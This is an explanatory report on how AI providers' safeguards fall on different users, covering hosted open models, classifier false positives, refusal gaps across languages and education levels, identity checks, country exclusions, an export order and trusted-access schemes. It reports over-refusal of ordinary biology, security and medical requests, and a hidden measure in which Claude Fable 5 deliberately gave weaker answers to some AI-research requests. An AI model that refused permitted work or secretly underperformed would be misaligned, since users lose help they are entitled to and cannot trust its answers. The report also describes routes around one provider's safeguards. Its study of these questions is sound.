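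Many people who have $5 can't easily send it to a company abroad. The World Bank estimated that 1.3 billion adults had no account with a bank or mobile-money service in 2024, and a mobile-money account often works only within one country. The clerk in Nairobi is fairly well placed because Kenya's M-Pesa service offers a virtual Visa card for foreign purchases. The student in Dhaka may find it harder because Bangladesh has long required foreign-currency spending on a card to be endorsed in the cardholder's passport. OpenRouter also accepts cryptocurrency, but according to ConductAtlas, OpenRouter never refunds those payments, while customers who pay in ordinary money can request a refund within 24 hours.

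Asking an open model a simple question takes less technical skill than building the model into other software, because OpenRouter and Together AI both have chat pages. In a Mozilla survey of 1,411 developers, 31% of those in South Asia and 16% of those in North America named a lack of specialised support as a difficulty with open models. Only 5% in South Asia reported no major challenges, compared with 21% in North America. The gap between the two regions may well be wider among ordinary users, since the survey covered only developers.

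Language is a smaller barrier for hosted open models than for local ones, because hosts can run large models. These may still be worse in Yoruba or Swahili than the best closed models, and the hosts' documentation and terms are often only in English.

It is also unclear how many chatbot users know they could use another company's copy of a large open model. To understand that option, a person has to know the difference between a model and the app that serves it, and most people have no reason to learn this.

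### How much use goes through hosts

The best public data come from OpenRouter. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic in *State of AI* and found that open-weight models handled about a third by late 2025. That share has since roughly doubled, to 69% of the tokens that could be attributed to an open or closed model, according to Tunguz in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*. Mozilla reports that in August 2026, eight of the ten models with the most tokens on OpenRouter had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China.

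These figures overstate how many people have left closed providers. OpenRouter attracts developers who like to compare models, while most people use a provider's own app. Some of OpenRouter's open-model traffic also goes to the makers' own servers, where the makers' rules apply. Closed providers look much stronger by revenue. Huxiu puts annual revenue at about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, compared with $10.7 billion for the main Chinese model businesses combined. But cheap tokens bring in little revenue, and the Chinese total excludes money paid to third-party hosts.

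Some people keep using a closed provider's tools after switching to another model. Anthropic's Claude Code sent the second-most tokens of any app to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash through OpenRouter. A programmer who switches models may therefore lose less than the earlier comparison of coding agents suggested.

Customers of these hosts are concentrated in richer regions. Aubakirova and colleagues estimated customers' locations from billing details. North America accounted for slightly less than half of spending for most of the period and Europe for roughly a fifth, while Asia's share rose from 13% to 31%. Africa, South America and Oceania together made up only a few percent. Measuring by spending gives less weight to people who choose cheap models, and an app's users in Lagos would count as American if an American company paid the bill. English made up 83% of tokens, though more than half of use came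 from outside the United States.

So the option that requires no hardware is available to many poorer people, but few of them appear to use it directly.

### Models built into phones

Apple builds a small language model into its recent devices and provides a framework that lets app developers use it (Apple, 2025). The model works offline and is free for developers, according to PhoneArena's *Apple announces Foundation Models framework to give developers direct access*. It requires an iPhone 15 Pro, an iPhone from the 16 series, or an iPad or Mac with Apple's own processors. The cheapest of those iPhones, the 16e, launched at $599, more than six months' income for someone earning $95 a month.

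Because the model runs on the phone, Apple has no hosted account to ban and no stream of requests to monitor. But Apple puts safeguards on the phone too. Tsai (2025) collected developers' reactions to the first test version, and one commenter complained that the "insane" guardrails checked both the request and the answer. Apple may have relaxed them since. WWDC Notes' *Explore prompt design & safety for on-device foundation models*, a summary of a session at Apple's developer conference, describes other safeguards developers can add, such as instructions to the model and limits on what users can enter.

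Apple's developer agreement also requires apps that use the model to have "reasonable guardrails", according to AI Productivity's *Apple's Updated Developer Agreement Sets New Rules for On-Device AI*, so Apple has grounds to reject or remove apps that lack them. Apple can also change the model in a system update, whereas Qwen's developer cannot change a copy that someone has downloaded to a laptop.

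Apple's on-device model is no substitute for a leading hosted one. WWDC Notes advises against using it for facts, mathematics or code. In *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning* on the Apple Developer Forums, an Apple engineer puts its limit at about 4,000 tokens, or some 3,000 English words, for the instructions, the conversation and the answer together.

Google and Microsoft have similar arrangements. Google's Gemini Nano runs on some Android phones, and Microsoft's Phi Silica runs on Windows computers that have at least 16 GB of memory and a processor designed for AI.

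Owners of these devices can usually run other models. A Mac owner can install llama.cpp and download an open-weight model without asking Apple. An iPhone owner can install an app that runs a small open-weight model, but in most countries the app must come from Apple's App Store. Whether running a model locally frees someone from a company's rules therefore depends on who controls the software, even when that person owns the hardware.

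### What is left of the second step

The second step is false as originally stated. Someone with an old phone, $5 and a way to pay can avoid a provider's safeguards by using a large open-weight model on a third-party host. The owner of a new iPhone can run a model locally and still be bound by Apple's rules.

A person can avoid every company's safeguards only by running an open-weight model on a machine whose software they control, whether they own or rent it. Someone who wants to avoid only one provider's safeguards can use another company's server and accept its rules. Neither option gives them a closed model such as Claude Fable 5.2, and they would still need an exemption from the provider to use one without its safeguards.

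This weakens the third step too, because people no longer need to buy expensive hardware to leave. A third-party host cuts the cost of leaving from thousands of dollars to a few for anyone who can pay online and accept a model some months behind the best. For poorer users, not having a usable bank card may now be a bigger obstacle than not having a powerful computer.

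## Harmless requests that get blocked, and whose they are

People who stay with a provider are subject to its safeguards, which also block or divert some harmless requests. When such a false positive occurs, the user may get a refusal, a warning that interrupts their work, or a fallback to a weaker model. How often this happens depends heavily on what people ask about. Their language and how they describe themselves can matter too, though the evidence for that is thinner.

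### How a classifier decides what to block

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, in September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that its cybersecurity safeguard works in two stages. First, a probe screens every request by reading the model's internal activity. If the probe detects something related to cybersecurity, a separate language model examines the conversation, and the safeguard uses both results to decide whether to block the request. For biology, the company writes detailed rules about what to allow, produces training examples from them and trains a classifier on the examples.

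No classifier separates harmful from harmless requests perfectly, so designers have to choose which mistakes they prefer. Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. The margin catches more harmful requests and also limits what people gain from minor tricks, because someone who gets just past the classifier usually reaches only the requests in the margin.

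Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months while the company built more precise classifiers.

In July 2026 Anthropic published the four categories into which it sorts cybersecurity requests:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
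|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing code that exploits a flaw | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, responding to an attack | Allow |

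Anthropic treats a blocked debugging request as a false positive. But its classifier intentionally blocks penetration testing, even when the work is legitimate, such as when a hospital hires someone to try to break into its network. Anthropic acknowledges that such tasks are part of security professionals' daily work, but it doesn't count these intended blocks as false positives, so its figures leave out much of the burden on these professionals.

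### What a blocked user loses

After a fallback in Anthropic's apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not help, because the original request is still in the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier chats. Text that someone else wrote can therefore trigger a fallback.

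Developers who use the API get no answer unless they have set up a fallback. To disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, Anthropic also charges them for requests that its biology classifier stops before the model has written anything. If Opus then answers, the developer pays for that answer too.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi argues that people who complain about fallbacks should compare them with using Opus all the time, because Anthropic would not have released the model to the public without safeguards. On that view, users who hit a fallback miss part of an improvement but lose nothing they had before. This is a good defence of releasing Fable 5 with crude classifiers, but it doesn't address whether some users get much less of the improvement than others.

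### The record of Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that its safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The Hacker News (2026) notes that this figure includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption rather than a false-positive rate.

The blocks were also concentrated in certain subjects, which the average doesn't show. In a small test in June, the pseudonymous author seconds0 gave 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5. The classifiers blocked 43 of them, including all 15 in high-school biology and 11 of 15 in virology, but none in mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. None of the 120 were blocked on Opus 4.8. Fifteen questions per subject are too few to give precise rates, but the pattern fits Anthropic's statement that it launched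 Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

Professional testers had similar trouble. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 fell back to Opus on about 8% of the tasks in the Artificial Analysis index and refused or diverted about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. The testing company Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 93% when Opus answered the blocked ones and 56% when Vals AI counted them as failures. These tests contain far more science than ordinary conversations do, so they better reflect what a scientist would have experienced than what most users did.

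On 30 June, Anthropic announced a stricter cybersecurity classifier, trained in response to the Amazon researchers' discovery. Yet its own tests had shown that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the software flaws that Fable 5 found in the researchers' report. The new classifier therefore blocked more harmless requests from programmers while denying attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. SecurityBrief US quotes a security practitioner whose team often triggered fallbacks by using terms central to defensive work, such as "CVEs", the standard catalogue entries for known software flaws.

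In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless biology uses in more detail, asked experts to comment and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Patients asking about symptoms or lab results and students asking about coursework should now have far less trouble. Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic doesn't consider it usable for professional biology research.

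Fable 5.1 brought a similar reduction for cybersecurity requests. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic told programmers to expect about 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code. Part of the reduction came from a rule change that lets the model look for flaws in source code. Fable 5.1 still blocked more defensive coding than Opus 5, a less capable model with a smaller safety margin.

Anthropic had also tried a safeguard that users couldn't see. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Claude Fable 5 at first gave deliberately weaker answers to some requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. After researchers protested, it promised to make these interventions visible and warned that users might see more false positives. Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible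 safeguard for weaknesses, so it has to be more robust, while a hidden one can target requests more narrowly (quoted in Willison, 2026, *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*). But a hidden false positive harms users more, because they may rely on the poor answer and have no reason to try another model.

### Why most blocks are mistakes

If harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose 100 out of a million requests are harmful, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 0.5% of the rest. It then blocks 99 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. These numbers are only an illustration, since providers rarely publish the real ones.

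| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless requests | About 5,000 | About 994,900 | 999,900 |

About 98% of the blocked requests are harmless. To make even half of the blocks correct, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate from 0.5% to about 0.01%. In general, if a share *p* of requests is harmful, the classifier detects a share *d* of those and wrongly blocks a share *f* of the rest, then:

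share of blocks that are mistakes = f(1 − p) ÷ [f(1 − p) + dp]

The formula also gives the number of extra harmless requests that a safety margin blocks. Suppose a looser setting would detect 95% of harmful requests and wrongly block 0.1% of harmless ones. Moving to the stricter setting stops four more harmful requests and about 4,000 more harmless ones, or 1,000 for each harmful one. If each of those 1,000 people gets a slightly worse answer from Opus, and the harmful request could have helped someone make a biological weapon, most people would accept the trade. They might not if the harmful request were for something that a search engine also provides.

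A single threshold can also burden some groups much more than others. Suppose that the harmless requests come from two groups, and the classifier makes more mistakes with the smaller one:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| False-positive rate | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 3,600 | 1,400 |
| Mistaken blocks per month for someone who asks 20 questions a day | 2.4 | 8.4 |

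The overall rate is still 0.5%, but Group B sends 10% of the requests and gets 28% of the mistaken blocks. This could happen if its members write in a language that was rare in the classifier's training data. Even with a classifier that treats every language alike, it could happen if Group B consists of nursing students, whose coursework often mentions drugs and diseases.

The same false-positive rate can also harm some users more than others. A programmer with accounts at three providers can paste a blocked question into another provider's chatbot, while a student who relies on one free chatbot may have to give up.

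### Differences by topic and price

The Fable 5 record is strong evidence that topic matters. The model's safeguards most affected biologists, medical workers, science students and programmers, who are not an especially poor group. Anthropic launched the model at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, and through subscription plans such as Pro, Max and Team. The company's broadest classifiers therefore mainly affected people who paid, or whose employers did. People who could afford only a weaker model were never diverted from Fable 5, but they never got its better answers either.

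The best models tend to get the strictest classifiers because they can do the most harm if misused. They are also the most expensive, which complicates the argument that safeguards bind the poor. As cheaper models gain the same abilities, providers may extend strict classifiers to them, and poorer users would then have more of their harmless requests blocked.

### Differences by language and dialect

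Studies of whether refusals vary by language have mixed results. *HealMed* (2026) asked four closed models open-ended medical questions in nine languages and collected 400 responses per language from each. GPT-4o explicitly refused 0.44% of the time overall, but 1.5% in Swahili and 2% in Zulu. It refused about 16 times in total, 14 of them in those two languages. Newer models almost never refused, with GPT-5.4 at 0.06% overall and Gemini 3 Flash at zero.

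English speakers can also get false positives. *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models with neutral prompts, in English and Swahili, about groups of people. GPT-5.2 refused 169 times in English and never in Swahili. It refused 17.8% of the English prompts about a "Black person". The study suggests that safety training, done mostly in English, had taught the model to react to certain English words instead of their meaning. Gemini refused no prompts in either language, so the problem is avoidable.

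Informal language may be another source of errors. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on rewriting hateful text without the hate, a legitimate task that moderators might need. The models wrongly refused much more often in Spanish. Text length didn't explain the difference, and informal style and idioms are a more likely cause, according to the paper.

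In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that toxicity filters were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. Those filters were much simpler than today's classifiers, so the result is a reason to test current systems for dialect bias, but it doesn't show how large any such bias is now.

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* lists Claude's test scores in languages that include Swahili and Yoruba. The scores leave out questions that classifiers blocked or that went unanswered, which make up at most 1.7% of the questions behind any score. Blocking rates on these tests can therefore differ between languages by no more than about 1.7 percentage points. One model scored 97.4% in German and 87.0% in Yoruba, so on these tests worse answers are a much bigger problem for Yoruba speakers than blocked questions. Real conversations may differ, because people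 ask about more sensitive subjects than test questions usually cover.

Providers could easily publish better data. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports wrongful refusals by language for three open-weight models. Anthropic publishes a pooled figure for seven languages, which don't include Swahili, Yoruba or Bengali. In its app, Fable 5.1 refused 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but the company ran this test without its production classifiers. The result shows that the model itself seldom refuses wrongly, but it doesn't measure how often the classifiers intervene.

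Outsiders who try to fill the gap usually rely on software to recognise refusals, and that software can misidentify them in African languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) tested an existing multilingual tool on answers in these languages. It scored below 70 out of 100 on F1, which combines how many of the refusals a tool finds with how often the answers it flags really are refusals. A tool trained on African languages scored above 90. Some published refusal rates for these languages may therefore be quite inaccurate.

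### Differences by education and income

The study closest to the question of income is about education. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models 1,817 multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. They put a short invented biography of the user before each question, or no biography as a control. Claude 3 Opus refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a foreigner with little education and poor English, compared with 3.6% without a biography. GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed no such increase.

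Claude's refusals were also often insulting. In some cases it told a user that a question lay outside their experience of life in a small village, although it had answered the same question correctly for other users. It refused to answer questions on subjects such as nuclear power and female anatomy when the user was an Iranian or Russian with little education.

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot this way, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that the biographies were caricatures. All the questions were in English, and newer models have replaced the three they tested. But chatbots that remember past conversations now hold similar information about their users, so the experiment would be worth repeating on current models.

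The claim that poorer people get more false positives from the same model is plausible but unproven, since no published study appears to measure false positives by users' income. Providers seldom know what their users earn, but they could compare false-positive rates by country or between free and paid accounts.

### Safeguards that protect the user

Some safeguards benefit the person whose request they affect. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in long conversations about suicide and self-harm with simulated users. Through the API, without added instructions, the model responded appropriately from start to finish in 60% of the conversations. In the company's app, where the model has standing instructions for such cases, the figure was 94%. For conversations that threatened children's safety, the figure rose from 84% to 100%. The margins of error are up to 14 percentage points, but the improvement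 is too large to be chance.

With the app's instructions, the model refused only 0.45% of harmless questions about suicide and self-harm, or about one in 220. Without them, it refused none. The instructions give people in crisis who use the app much better protection, but occasionally cause the model to refuse a harmless question from a social worker or a novelist.

People who run an open-weight model at home get no such instructions unless they add them. This may suit an adult who wants fewer restrictions, but it is riskier for a teenager. Rules against writing scam messages also protect people who never use the model, including those with little money to lose.

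It isn't always clear which answer protects the user. Anthropic's graders marked some of Fable 5.1's answers about illegal drugs as failures for explaining how to inject more safely, even though many of the answers discouraged drug use. The app's instructions make such answers much rarer, which could endanger people who will inject anyway.

Speakers of less common languages may get too little of this protection. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) compared how four open-weight models handled 100 prompts in English and Somali. The models refused 83% to 100% of the prompts in English, but only 5% to 60% in Somali. Llama-3.1-8B refused every prompt in English and 7% in Somali. Some of the Somali answers may have been too poor to help anyone do harm, because small models are often weak in such languages. But a Somali speaker thinking of suicide can't count on a model to recognise the danger, and counting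 only false positives would miss that failure and make the lower refusal rate look like an advantage.

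## Identity checks, excluded countries and trusted access

A provider can apply different rules to different users of the same model. It can ask some users for identification, refuse whole countries, or loosen a classifier for people it has approved. The fourth step of the argument, that safeguards bind poorer people while richer people can avoid them by running a model themselves, does not account for these differences. If users with money, documents or a well-known employer get looser rules, safeguards could restrict poorer people most even when everyone stays on the provider's servers.

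### Who has to show identification

OpenAI announced checks of government identity documents in April 2025, according to Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, and Anthropic introduced its own checks a year later. Neither company checks everyone. The table compares the rules in Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* and OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*.

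| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| When it asks | For certain capabilities, in routine checks, and for safety or legal reasons | Before access to certain products, features, models or programmes |
| What it accepts | Passports, driving licences and identity cards from most countries | The same from supported countries, plus residence and work permits |
| What it refuses | Copies, digital IDs, temporary paper IDs, student and employee cards | The same |
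| After a failed check | More attempts, then a form to request a review by staff | Sometimes another attempt, but staff cannot override the result |

A user who has the right document photographs it with a phone or webcam and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says the check typically takes less than five minutes. Persona, an outside company, collects the images and stores them on Anthropic's behalf.

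OpenAI users who fail an identity check keep their existing access, so they remain under the ordinary safeguards. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, which could be awkward for a freelancer with several clients. Anthropic, by contrast, says it may ban an account after verification, for reasons that include being under 18 and signing up from an unsupported country.

People with a corporate account may never have to show identity documents. The news site Techzine reports that Anthropic's revised privacy policy, in force since 8 July 2026, allows identity checks on the Free, Pro and Max plans but doesn't apply to business customers. A self-employed bookkeeper on the free plan could therefore face a check that a bank employee using Claude at work might not. Techzine says the consequences of refusing are unclear and could range from extra filters to a complete block.

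### People without documents

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. The number was just over a billion in 2017 and 850 million in 2021. Women's World Banking's *Why women lack ID* (2026) reports that over 85% of these people live in low- or lower-middle-income countries, and that 412 million live in sub-Saharan Africa.

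These totals overstate how many people an identity check could shut out. More than half of those without documents are children, and Claude doesn't accept users under 18. That leaves at most about 400 million adults. Across low- and middle-income countries, 95% of adults have identification, according to Biometric Update's *Major financial inclusion progress made since 2011, World Bank says*. But the share is below 70% in eight African countries, including Mozambique, Tanzania and Uganda.

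The World Bank's *Global Dataset*, which uses figures from 2021, found that adults in low-income countries were less likely to have identification if they were in the poorest 40%, lived in the countryside or had only primary schooling. Of those without identification, 46% cited the paperwork they would need as a reason, 44% the distance to a registration office and 40% the cost. Women often face higher barriers. In Niger, the share of women with identification is about 20 percentage points lower than the share of men.

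Many of these adults can't reach a provider's identity check. About 41% of adults without identification say they cannot buy a SIM card, and 155 countries require identification to register one. Claude's website requires a phone number at login, so someone without documents may be unable to open an account even if Anthropic never asks for identification.

A person can also have identification that a provider doesn't accept. Anthropic and OpenAI accept only physical identity cards, but some governments are moving the cards onto phones. Indonesia's app has about 16 million users.

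For now, identity checks probably exclude few people who would otherwise use hosted models, because providers require them only for certain uses and most people without identity documents are children or offline. The checks would matter much more if providers or governments required them for every account.

### Countries that providers leave out

In mid-2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* left out mainland China, Hong Kong, Russia, Belarus, Iran, Syria, Cuba, North Korea and Venezuela. More than 1.7 billion people live in these places, about four-fifths of them in mainland China. Anyone who uses ChatGPT from one of these places risks losing their account.

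The list includes Afghanistan, Burundi, Somalia and South Sudan. It omits only two of the countries that the World Bank classed as low-income in July 2025, North Korea and Syria. Politics therefore explains the exclusions much better than poverty does.

US sanctions probably explain why OpenAI doesn't serve Iran, Cuba and North Korea. But sanctions aren't the only reason for exclusion, since OpenAI still doesn't serve Syria even though the US lifted most of its sanctions on the country in 2025. Sometimes a country's own government is responsible. China blocks ChatGPT and requires official approval for public chatbots, so OpenAI could not freely serve the country even if it wanted to. In spring 2023, OpenAI cut off Italy for about four weeks after its data-protection authority intervened.

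Providers also exclude countries by choice. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) cites legal, regulatory and security risks. The company fears that Chinese law could force firms to share data with intelligence services, and that those firms could use Claude's answers to train competing models. It therefore also refuses to serve any company more than half owned by firms based in an unsupported region, even if it operates elsewhere. For example, an engineer in Singapore can lose access to Claude at work if Chinese firms own most of the employer.

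Rich countries can be left out too. VentureBeat's *Anthropic brings Claude AI to more countries* reported that in 2023 Anthropic opened Claude's website to users in 95 countries, but not Canada. Canadians could already use ChatGPT at the time.

Moving to a supported country doesn't always give people access immediately. According to Anthropic's *I don't have a phone number from a supported location*, users must be physically in a supported location and have a phone number from one. Someone who arrives in Colombia from Venezuela with only a Venezuelan SIM card would have to get a new number first.

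Income matters more once a provider has excluded someone, because people who can't afford a good computer may have to settle for a free Chinese chatbot.

### The export order of June 2026

An American company can also lose the right to serve countries on its own list of supported countries. On 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a US export control order. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the order came from the Commerce Department.

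The order took effect at once. Because Anthropic couldn't reliably tell Americans from foreigners in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed available.

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The government had learned of the bypass found by Amazon's researchers. According to Anthropic, they had essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case, the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model that Anthropic later tested could do the same, including its small Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, the order kept little from attackers.

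Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Others thought the company had invited the order by describing its model as too dangerous to release broadly.

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, but the company's foreign partners had to wait. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 became available again the next day. In exchange, Anthropic promised to watch for and fix security problems, contribute to standards for later models and tell the government about malicious use, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

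Customers with money also lost access during those 18 days. A New York bank lost Fable 5 on the same evening as a student in Dhaka, and neither could buy a copy to run themselves. The bank may have had more work to do than the student, because companies build models into their software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised clients to find every internal tool that could send requests to the two models. Under US export law, giving a foreign employee in the United States access to controlled technology can count as an export, so an automated tool that forwarded such an employee's request could have broken the rules.

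Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The government may limit who can use other models too. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to restrict the rollout of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

No government could have withdrawn a downloaded model in this way. Governments can order websites to remove a model, or make it illegal to use, but existing copies still run. A mediocre local model may therefore be worth keeping as a backup for a clinic or a small firm. Qwen3-32B, which fits in an 18 GB file, can't replace Fable 5, but it would keep working if a provider cut off all its models.

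If Anthropic's identity checks had established its users' nationalities, it could have cut off only foreigners and kept serving Americans. Its current checks might not be enough for this, because it accepts driving licences, which usually don't show citizenship. A provider that asked everyone for a passport could cut off only the users an order covers. That would spare its domestic customers but make such orders easier for a government to issue.

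### Trusted access for security work

Identity checks can also benefit users. Daybreak, OpenAI's trusted access scheme for cybersecurity, reduces refusals for approved users. OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with a physical security key, a small device that you plug into a computer or tap against a phone. Applicants must be at least 18, and Daybreak isn't available in every region.

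The key protects accounts with loosened safeguards, which are worth stealing. A thief who learns the password still can't sign in without the key. A passkey stored on a phone or in a password manager doesn't meet the requirement, because OpenAI wants one that nobody can copy.

If the plan costs $20 a month and the key costs a one-time $30, the first year costs $270. That is 0.6% of annual income for someone who earns $3,750 a month, 6% for someone who earns $375 and 24% for someone who earns $95. Security professionals usually earn more than their country's average, so few applicants would have to spend as much as 24%, though a student learning the trade might.

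Buying a key can be harder outside rich countries. OpenAI offers a discounted pair only in the US, the UK and the European Economic Area. Forrester warns that keys may be unavailable in some places, which would in practice exclude people there from the models. It also warns that people with limited dexterity or vision may find keys difficult to use.

Organisations apply through a separate process and can get more access. Daybreak has two levels, Blue and Red. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's flagship, Astra, keeps its standard safeguards unless the user has Red. Organisations with Red can also use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a specialised security model, and may apply for its successor. Approved users meet some blocks because OpenAI's usage policies still apply.

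Individuals have little recourse when verification goes wrong. After finding a fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some Blue users, apologised and asked them to reapply, without guaranteeing that they would get it back. In a thread on the company's forum, *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a paying customer describes completing the identity check and then being told that their identity couldn't be verified or that the account was ineligible. OpenAI's support staff cannot override such a decision or explain the checks behind it. An organisation can at least ask its OpenAI account team for help.

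Anthropic runs a similar scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work. Since October, qualifying professionals have been able to apply for one of three access levels, each of which includes Mythos 5.1 and classifiers that block less.

OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites three groups of defenders to apply for subsidised access: nonprofits, operators of critical infrastructure and volunteers who maintain open-source software. The subsidy could help a poor hospital or an unpaid programmer, though OpenAI doesn't promise funding to everyone who qualifies.

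### Trusted access for biology

Institutional ties matter even more in biology. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions with service agreements. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before giving them a less restricted service. It admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

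Anthropic has been developing its life sciences verification programme with the US government. By late August 2026 it had enrolled the first participants, who can use Mythos-class models for biological research. Anthropic has published little about who qualifies, but its *Claude Mythos access* lets people sign up for news on whether their organisation may be eligible, so an independent biologist would presumably find it hard to get in.

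Separately, in August, Anthropic offered 10,000 scientists a year of Claude, with standard seats free and seats with five times the usage limits at $15 a month. The principal investigator, who heads the laboratory, has to apply and can then add the other members. Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026) restricts the offer to accredited universities and nonprofit research institutes, so a biotech start-up doesn't qualify even if it has little money. Even a laboratory that takes only free seats must provide a valid payment method.

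The discount doesn't loosen any safeguards. Fable models still block professional biology for these scientists, who have to use the less capable Opus models for that work. A poorly funded virology laboratory can therefore get Claude free and still face the same restrictions as before, while a mathematics laboratory on the same plan gets nearly the full benefit of Fable.

Anthropic has sometimes offered funding and looser safeguards together. Its grants for rare disease research, which closed to applicants in August, gave free credits, and Anthropic said that projects likely to trigger the biology classifiers might be eligible for exemptions. A small nonprofit that studies genetic diseases affecting fewer than one person in 50,000 is one group using Claude for such research. Small organisations can pass these checks if someone designs a scheme for them.

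### The case for and against approving people one by one

The best argument for trusted access is that strict classifiers do little good among people who have passed a check. In the earlier example, 100 of a million requests were harmful, and the stricter setting blocked about 1,000 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. If only one in a million requests from approved users is harmful, the stricter setting would block about 100,000 extra harmless requests for each extra harmful one. Approval lets the provider use a looser setting for these users while keeping the stricter one for everyone else.

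Providers also have sensible reasons to prefer institutions. A university can confirm who works there, supervise dangerous experiments and discipline someone who breaks the rules. Checking an institution also costs less per person. If a review takes $500 of staff time, that is $20 each for a laboratory of 25 people and $500 for a researcher working alone. Without trusted access schemes, hospitals and software maintainers would have to defend themselves with models that refuse much of that work, while attackers could use open-weight models that don't refuse it.

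These checks measure how easy someone is to verify, which is only loosely related to how dangerous they are. A consultant in Lagos who tests banks' security may be as trustworthy as someone doing the same job at a large London firm. But the consultant has to pay for the plan and find a key, and OpenAI may not offer Daybreak in Nigeria, while the London tester can rely on the employer's approval. Neither company appears to publish approval rates by country or income, so outsiders can't tell how often people like the consultant are turned away.

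Exemptions could also weaken the pressure to improve the ordinary safeguards, since the professionals most likely to complain would no longer face them. That hasn't happened so far. Anthropic reduced false positives for all users of Fable 5.1 while expanding its schemes for professionals.

The fourth step is partly right within the hosted service. Poorer people are less likely to have the documents, paid plan or employer that would qualify them for looser rules. But affiliation seems to matter more than income. A graduate student on a small stipend can gain access through a laboratory, while a well-paid independent researcher may have no way to apply. Providers could narrow that gap by letting national cybersecurity agencies, professional associations or local universities vouch for people who work alone, but they would have to decide which of those bodies to trust.

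## How falling inference costs change the reach of safeguards

The fifth step of the argument is that the safeguards on hosted models bind fewer people as local inference gets cheaper. But "cheaper inference" can mean three things. The price companies charge to use a model on their servers has fallen quickly. The cost of a home machine that can run a model of some fixed ability, such as GPT-4's, has fallen more slowly, and probably hardly at all for people who had to buy the machine in 2026. The cost of running the best open-weight model at home has risen, and nobody can buy a copy of the best closed models.

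### How fast hosted prices fall

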